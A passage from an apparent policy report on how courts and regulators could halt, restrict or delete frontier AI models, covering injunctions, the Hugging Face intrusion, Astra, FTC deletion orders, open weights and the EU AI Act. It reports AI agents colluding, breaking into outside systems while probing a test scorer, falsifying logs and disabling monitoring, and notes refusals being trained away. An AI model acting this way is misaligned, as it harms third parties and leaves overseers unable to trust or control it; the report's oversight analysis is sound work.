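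Some of that work had already resumed when OpenAI made the announcement. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but the company was using smaller runs to watch how the models behaved and to test its safeguards. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The headline of Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, is probably the fairest description.

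OpenAI chose which projects to freeze and resumed them one at a time. A judge would have to list the projects in a court order in advance, knowing much less about which runs were dangerous. The judge could ask OpenAI to propose the list, but then the company would be deciding what the halt covered.

Anthropic's two interruptions earlier in the year differed. In February, it rolled Mythos Preview back to an earlier checkpoint, discarding what the model had learned since then. If Anthropic had only paused the run, the reward hacking would still have been there when training resumed. The April freeze applied to the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, so other kinds of training could have continued.

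If a court found that a developer had trained a model unlawfully after a certain date, it might also want to order a rollback. It could do so only if the developer had kept a checkpoint from before that date. Checkpoints from a long run take up a lot of storage, and developers may delete many of them during the run. An order to preserve the existing checkpoints would place little burden on the developer, and the court could issue it before deciding whether to stop the run. Perez found that none of the forty instruments in his survey fully specifies what must be preserved when a system stops.

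### Brazil's order against Meta

Courts and regulators can also restrict what goes into a training run. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its generative AI. Meta had just changed its privacy policy to allow training on people's public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The ANPD thought Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard to object and had not protected children's data. It gave Meta five working days to show it had complied and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then worth about $9,000.

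Meta kept training models during the ban. On 23 July, three weeks in, it released Llama 3.1, its largest model until then. It didn't need to stop a training run because it could leave Brazilian posts out of the data. The visible disruption was in Brazil, where Meta withdrew its generative AI features while it negotiated with the ANPD.

The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, give them a simpler way to refuse, and leave out the data of people under 18 for the time being. The order, backed by the threat of a small fine, changed how Meta collected data in Brazil within two months, and it worked reasonably well as a privacy measure.

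An order like this would do little for Florida. Barring OpenAI from using children's conversations would protect the children, but OpenAI has many other sources of data, and its models would learn to write code or find software flaws without those conversations. Restricting an input slows a developer only if the input is important and hard to replace. An ordinary privacy penalty is also small compared with the money in a training run. In the example above, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day costs more than 600 times the ANPD's daily fine.

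### How a court could check

A court has no inspectors at OpenAI, and a judge in Highlands County is unlikely to recognize a reinforcement learning run on a scheduler. Normally the court would rely on sworn statements from the company's managers, who could be punished for contempt if they lied. Florida's lawyers could also demand documents and question engineers under oath. The judge could appoint an expert to check compliance and could order OpenAI to pay for it.

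The expert could examine several kinds of records, starting with the scheduler's log of which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips. Checkpoints are dated, so a new one made during a halt would be strong evidence of a breach. OpenAI's monitoring system should also leave records. In August the company said this monitoring was compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools and models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and that it aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider may also have records.

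These records mostly come from the company the court is trying to check. An expert would need direct access to the scheduler and a complete list of the company's computing clusters, because a log from one data centre doesn't cover the others. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to identify from a data centre's power use, since the chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

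Outsiders had the same difficulty with OpenAI's voluntary pause. 刘 quotes online commenters who asked what evidence anyone outside the company could see, and some suspected that OpenAI had cited safety to hide a training run that had gone badly. No public evidence supports that suspicion, but the public had no way to rule it out. An injunction without a provision for access could leave Florida waiting for OpenAI to publish a blog post, as the public waited for one from Anthropic after its rollback.

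Amodei's September proposal included placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Perez notes that Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. Evaluators who already understood the company's systems could report to a court much faster than a newly appointed expert. Whether they would be free to do so depends on their contracts with the company, so a judge should settle that in the order.

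### Moving the work abroad

OpenAI could not avoid an injunction by moving a training run to another country. A Florida injunction binds the company, its officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knows about the order and actively helps them break it. If OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco restarted the run in Norway, the company would still be violating the order. An order that covered only training in Florida or the United States would be much easier to avoid.

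Copying a 14-terabyte checkpoint over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes. But the developer would also need its training software and data, and a data centre with tens of thousands of suitable chips available. Chips are scarce in such numbers, and customers often reserve them long in advance. Export controls might also be an obstacle if the government required a licence to send the weights abroad. Moving a single large run would hardly be worthwhile to avoid a short halt.

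During a longer halt, researchers could leave OpenAI for a foreign developer, or for an American one that the order did not name, and take their knowledge with them. The injunction would not normally bind them after they left unless they were helping OpenAI evade it. A foreign partner that already held a copy of the weights would be harder to stop. It might be acting for itself rather than for OpenAI, and a Florida judge would have little power over a company with no staff, money or customers in the United States.

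## Stopping AI that a developer uses internally

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test on OpenAI's own machines. No customer was using the agents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut it off without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another week to trace it to its own test. No public authority appears to have known about the attack while it was happening, and no US agency had a power designed to stop such a test.

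### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company ran it without the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI began selling it to the public on 9 July, while the test was running.

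OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

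OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response.

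Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The attack may already have been fading by then, as Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

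OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only because of a separate alarm. On 19 July its monitoring detected agents interfering with its research computers. The next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken some of the same passwords and keys. Perez puts the delay at four days, counting from Hugging Face's announcement. The delay was seven days counting from the end of the intrusion and nine from its start.

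### Nine days to shut down one family of models

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and blocked anyone from running it again. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the experimental model's family and locking its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the model and on others derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

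OpenAI took nine days to find the last copy, even though it had full access to its own systems and strong reasons to hurry. An outside inspector who relied on the company's list on 23 July would have declared the halt complete six days too early. A halt order for an internal model would therefore have to cover its checkpoints and the models derived from it, and require a search for copies.

OpenAI also lacked good tools for stopping its own tests. After the attack it began building a system to find and halt them across the company, and it promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart. For the most serious alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

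OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but somewhat flattering, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from this attack.

### The restrictions on Astra

In August OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra, which had caused no known harm and had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 6 August the company concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks against many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

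OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Work that met them could continue in isolated environments, with stronger protection for the weights and limited access to networks and tools. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity.

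On 18 August OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements but that "a significant number" of activities were still on hold. It was moving safety research into the secure environments first. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, and it was preparing to release the model with extra safeguards. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

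OpenAI made these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff assesses models and advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

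Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. OpenAI made a real sacrifice to keep that commitment, but a company can rewrite its own rules. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause training if a model's abilities became too advanced for its safeguards. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

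### Why internal use is hard to halt from outside

An internal model has no customers to notice whether it has stopped after a halt order. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, by contrast, its customers knew within hours. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents only because they attacked it. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network, which outsiders could not have known if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

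Internal use also shares machines and staff with work that an order might permit. OpenAI was both selling and testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so an order to switch it off would have cut off paying customers as well as stopping the test. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. Staff then had to work out which projects could safely resume, and a regulator would have needed the same people to make those decisions.

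A complete ban on internal use would also hinder repairs. After the attack, OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses. An AI developer may need its models to make its systems safe, just as the operators at Peach Bottom still had to cool the reactors after the shutdown.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually good access, including more than a thousand complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the company chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. Their assignment excluded OpenAI's response to the attack and the agents' intrusion into the company's own network. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and returned partly because the first sets of records were incomplete. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the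 analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the investigators found small parts that agents had falsified. An inspector checking a halt would therefore want some records that the agents could not alter, such as logs kept on separate machines.

An investigator without OpenAI's cooperation learns much less. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even so, the state took months to get this far, and a regulator issuing an emergency order would need the facts within hours.

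### What makes an order enforceable

Halting an internal model is in some ways easier than halting a public product. The developer can withdraw it without cutting off a hospital or a business, and there are no resellers to persuade. Users can't get around the halt with a VPN, because they are the company's own employees and programs. A court could order the company to list everyone with access. Any of these people might also report a violation, and California law protects some AI safety staff who do.

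The developer is also easy to find and punish. OpenAI, for example, has offices, revenue and executives within reach of American courts, whereas DeepSeek had no offices outside China when Italy ordered it to stop.

But an authority has to know which developer to send the order to. Until 20 July nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI, so a judge could not have named the company even in an emergency order. By the time OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, it had already stopped the test.

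The authorities first sought to secure evidence. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but it had not. The distinction matters because many powers over AI apply only to products.

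### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly than most AI laws. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the risks of using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

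The attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and this attack injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified records might fit this category, since ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. If they did, and the 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, three weeks after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

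New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. A 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. Faster reporting would have helped little, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its own framework could have more effect. If OpenAI had carried on with Astra in breach of its commitment to pause, California could have sued for a penalty of up to $1 million. Leaving the 100,000 chips in the earlier example idle would cost that much in about four hours. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 gives a voluntary pause some legal backing, but it does not let the state decide when a developer must pause.

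Federal powers over internal use are indirect for now, though one proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, is more ambitious. Within Anthropic, for example, the June export-control order applied only to foreign employees. Perez notes that Executive Order 14,409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But a prosecution comes after the damage, and federal hacking law mainly covers intentional access. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

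### Internal models under the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes much of a developer's internal work. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, as well as models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside such a setting.

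According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the obligations for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not create rules of their own.

The experimental model behind most of the attack would probably fall outside the Act, because OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case, because once OpenAI had put it on sale in the EU, the company had obligations for the model and further tests of it were no longer pre-release tests. A coding model that a developer uses to build and maintain its public chatbot is also a doubtful case, because that work may well be essential to a service for others. A developer that wanted to avoid the Act would do better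 to use a separate model for research than its commercial one.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, four months after the attack. He already had some influence over the company. In 2025 he cleared its restructuring after it signed a binding agreement to take security measures, including setting up an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

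The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or oversight. He wants the court to order the company to end those practices and remove the danger to the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and wants each of the two defendants (the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company) to pay up to $2,500 per violation.

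The penalties could be tiny. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations for each defendant, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is roughly the value of the free model access that Wijk and colleagues used in their investigation. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

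The court's orders could matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay. California has a more direct case than Florida for controlling work inside the company, because OpenAI is based there and the state's suit is about the testing itself.

OpenAI's best argument may be that it has already dealt with the problem. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singled it out over a challenge facing every major developer. Bonta replies that the danger continues, citing similar attacks that came to light later and OpenAI's own finding in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its losses of control.

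If Bonta wins, the judge would probably set conditions for testing rather than ban internal use. Those conditions could follow OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, which include isolated environments, constant monitoring and a separate decision on each activity. A court order could add outside inspection and penalties for violations, and OpenAI could not drop the conditions on its own. Banning all hacking tests would be a mistake, because internal testing led OpenAI to restrict Astra.

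## Orders to delete models, and weights already released

If Anthropic had been ordered to delete Fable 5's weights, it could not have restored the model in July. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has obtained several deletion orders since 2019. None involved a frontier model, but they show how deletion works when one company controls the files. Once a developer has published its weights, deleting its own copy achieves very little.

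### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over this and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The two sides settled, and the FTC issued its final order in May 2021. Under the terms in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete:

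- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, any face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) made from the pictures of users who had not expressly agreed to this
- within 90 days, all "Affected Work Product", meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users

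The phrase "in part" makes the last item very broad. Everalbum would have to delete a model trained on a million pictures even if only one came from an Ever user. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule probably also covers later versions, because a model retrained on lawful pictures is still derived partly from the original ones. It is less clear whether the rule covers a new model trained only on an affected model's answers, and an order against a frontier developer would have to settle that.

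For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. But the order did not require anyone from outside to search the company's computers for copies.

The public evidence that Everalbum obeyed is thin. The FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report after a privacy group asked for it, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. In that report Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, covers the deletions in one sentence, saying that it sent the required statements on time. It does not list the models or say where it had kept copies. The law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led to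 the destruction of algorithms, but the report proves only that the company told the FTC so, under threat of prosecution for lying.

The FTC's order may not have caused Everalbum to delete its data and algorithms. The company said it had already deleted them by the time the FTC finalised the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020 and continued selling face recognition to businesses and governments. The company said it had trained the software it now sold on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought abroad.

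### The Rite Aid order

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid settled in December 2023, and a federal court entered the order on 26 February 2024.

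Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". According to The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*, it had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify everyone it had shared them with and tell those recipients to do the same. The second deadline mattered because two outside companies had helped to build the database. But an instruction from a former customer is weaker than an order addressed to the contractor.

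Here too the FTC relied on the company's word. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement* explains that Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion in writing. Its chief executive also had to certify each year that the company was following the order. The deletion can't have stopped much, because Rite Aid said it had abandoned the technology more than three years earlier.

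Rite Aid's five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance probably mattered more than having to delete its old system. Without the ban, it could have bought a new one. A settlement with Clearview AI, which sells face searches, required the company to delete old faceprints but doesn't stop it from making them again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Deletion Rights Must Be a Priority in Privacy Legislation*. A frontier developer that deletes a model still has its code, its training data and the staff who built it. Unless the order also forbids a replacement, the developer can train one, losing only some months and the cost of a training run.

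### Could the FTC delete a frontier model?

Rite Aid was accused of using face recognition unfairly, whereas the earlier cases mostly concerned data that companies had obtained or kept unlawfully. Lawfare highlights this shift when introducing a discussion of the remedy. The shift matters for frontier AI because a regulator worried about hacking would object to what a model can do, whatever data the developer used to train it.

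The legal basis for these orders is uncertain. Companies agreed to them in settlements, and Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had ruled on the remedy. He argues that deleting a model trained on a vast dataset could be grossly disproportionate, because the unlawful data may have contributed almost nothing to it. The remedy could also let a small claim threaten a whole company. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to destroy every OpenAI model that incorporates its articles, relying on a copyright statute that lets judges order the destruction of equipment for making unlawful copies.

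Wilf-Townsend wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause and whether a narrower remedy would work. Those tests would make it hard to justify deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Suspending the model is a narrower remedy, and a judge could later lift the suspension.

The FTC has also become somewhat less enthusiastic about ordering deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, noted that the agency's recent settlements with OkCupid and Disney required no deletion.

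### Why deletion is hard to verify

An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that no other copy of the weights exists. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original. A developer may have copies in backups, on test machines and on a cloud partner's servers. In July OpenAI needed nine days to find the last checkpoint of one family of experimental models.

Inspectors could search for copies by hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that is the same for identical files. But if someone changes one weight out of a trillion, the file gets a completely different hash while the model behaves almost exactly as before. Inspectors could also run a suspicious file and compare its answers with the banned model's, but only after finding the file.

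A developer can make deletion easier to check by preparing for it. If it stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the keys in secure hardware, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy useless. Logs on separate machines can show who decrypted or moved the weights. These measures don't help if an employee saved an unencrypted copy before the company introduced them, so a regulator would need to require them well before any emergency.

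Deletion can also destroy evidence that another authority wants, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Everalbum order let the company keep anything that another legal duty required it to keep, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear to that deletion as well.

For a frontier model, a court might do better to have the developer encrypt one copy, give the key to someone independent and delete all other copies. Investigators could still study the model, and the developer could get it back if the court had made a mistake. But someone could steal the encrypted copy, or a later government could release it.

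### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of a model in 2023, before it had decided to release one publicly. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central website has to store it.

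Meta responded with copyright takedown requests. GitHub, for example, removed a program that downloaded the weights. This made LLaMA harder to find, but Meta had no practical way to stop everyone sharing the files.

By mid-March a programmer had a version of the model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration over cost and safety concerns, but it had already published its training data and code. Other developers released "deltas", files that recorded only how their weights differed from Meta's. Anyone who had Meta's weights could add the delta to them to get the new model, so the developers never had to distribute Meta's weights themselves.

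In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### How far a published model spreads

Developers now publish much larger models on purpose. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights and is one of the year's leading open-weight models. Its licence is a lightly modified form of the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work. Moonshot mainly added a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name.

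Smaller models spread further because more people can run them. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen family in many sizes, said in September 2025 that people had downloaded its models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 modified versions. A regulator can't determine how many copies exist from the download count, because automated systems often inflate it by downloading the same file repeatedly, and it excludes copies that people pass on privately.

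The size of a model determines who can run it. Each weight takes up a fixed number of bits, and engineers can round the weights to save space, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights need:

1 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

A widely used type of data centre chip has 80 GB of memory:

500 GB ÷ 80 GB = 6.25

The model therefore needs at least seven such chips. A standard server has eight, which leaves 140 GB for the text it is processing. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its weights to produce each word or part of a word, but the next one may need different weights, so the server keeps all the weights in memory.

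| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A powerful workstation or one data centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several chips |

At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour used earlier, renting the eight-chip server would cost $20 an hour, which is trivial for a company and affordable for many criminals. An enthusiast who accepts slow answers can also run the largest models on cheaper machines with plenty of ordinary memory.

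Keeping a copy is easier still. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes have, the 500 GB file takes a little over an hour to download:

4,000 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

An order that arrives a day after publication would therefore be too late to keep the weights from anyone who was waiting for them.

### After an order to the developer

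Suppose a US court orders an American company to withdraw a trillion-weight model it published a month ago. The company can close its app and API within hours and delete the files from its Hugging Face page. By then, other users will have uploaded copies of the weights to their own pages, often rounded to fewer bits or trained further for a particular job. Those pages stay up unless Hugging Face removes them.

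Hugging Face is a US company, so a US court could order it to remove a model. The company could start with exact copies and with modified versions whose pages name the original model. Uploaders provide that information themselves, though, so anyone who wanted to evade the order could leave it out. ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, would be harder for a US court to reach, and copies shared over BitTorrent would remain.

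Commercial inference services would be the next target. These companies host open-weight models and charge customers to use them, and they would have no duty to stop if the order named only the developer. They are fairly easy to find because they advertise which models they offer. A service could offer the model under another name, but a large one would risk its whole business for a single product. An authority could also target the rented chips that many of these services run on.

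Businesses that run the model on their own machines are less visible. If the government banned its use, banks, hospitals and large software companies would probably comply, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. The developer could not ban its use on the government's behalf, because the MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing permission from people who have kept to its terms. Even with such a clause, the developer could only sue, because it cannot switch off someone else's copy.

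A halt order could most easily stop the developer's future releases. Users would be left with a model that gradually fell behind its competitors, and most businesses would eventually move to a better one. This would do little about misuse, because a model that can write a working attack today will still be able to write it in two years, although defenders may have repaired the flaw it exploits by then.

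The developer also can't repair copies that other people hold. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave out a classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. They can also train away the model's own refusals. In 2023 researchers did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and it then refused very few harmful requests.

The government would also need a different legal power from the one it used in June, because US export controls generally exclude already-published technology and software. The European Commission's power to recall a model has a firmer legal basis, but a recall couldn't retrieve downloaded copies either.

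### Control before release

These are reasons to decide whether to restrict a model before its weights are published. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI and concluded that most depend on limiting access to models, including by restricting open release. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but one can accept their technical point without sharing that goal.

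Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as ready to use, with no technical obstacle. They give their lowest rating to two alternatives: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. That rating means that not even working prototypes exist or that important details are still undefined. They hope to exempt personal computers from monitoring, but warn that this may not be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. A government that allows publication now may therefore have to choose later between tolerating a dangerous model and inspecting people's laptops.

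The case for open publication is also strong. Outside researchers can examine published weights instead of relying on what the developer tells them. Hospitals and law firms can run a model without sending confidential records to another company, and small firms can build on it without a large supplier's permission. Open weights also protect users from a sudden halt like the one that affected Fable 5's customers.

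Supporters of open publication also argue that a regulator should ask how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing software. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took roughly this approach in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor their risks. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but the argument is weaker for a model with Mythos's hacking ability, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

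Whether an open-weight model needs approval before release should therefore depend on its abilities. Requiring approval for every such model would burden thousands of harmless projects, and most small models add little to what is already available. But a model that can break into well-protected systems without human help should be tested before publication, because a halt order could not keep it out of circulation afterward.

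The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months. If open publication continues unchecked, halting a closed model may delay public access to similar abilities by less than a year. The gap also gives officials some time to test a closed model and decide what to do before an open one catches up. But the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American approval rule would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in Beijing. The United States could tell American hosting sites and inference services not to offer it, but by then people could already have downloaded it from China.

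## Halt powers written for AI in Europe and proposed in the United States

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market. Of the forty AI governance texts that Perez surveyed, only the AI Act has a binding provision for halting the model itself rather than a service or system built on it. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, and Anthropic has proposed letting California ask a court to block one. As of early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have used Article 93 against any model, and neither American proposal was law.

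### How Article 93 works

The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three of them, in order of severity: demanding information, testing a model and requiring the company to act.

The office can begin with written questions under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, or it needs to investigate a risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the company may have to give access to, including the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission can ask for every kind of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company turn off logs that would show what the testers were doing.

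*Article 93* then lets the European Commission ask the company to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

Although the article calls these measures requests, a company that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion in the three months to June would come to $26.8 billion over a year, so its maximum fine would be:

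0.03 × $26.8 billion ≈ $800 million

A recall is the most severe measure but has the fewest written conditions. It need only be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An EU court would probably still ask why a milder measure would not have worked, and the Commission would struggle to answer without having tested the model.

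The ordinary procedure is slow for an emergency. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. If the company then refuses to comply, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it.

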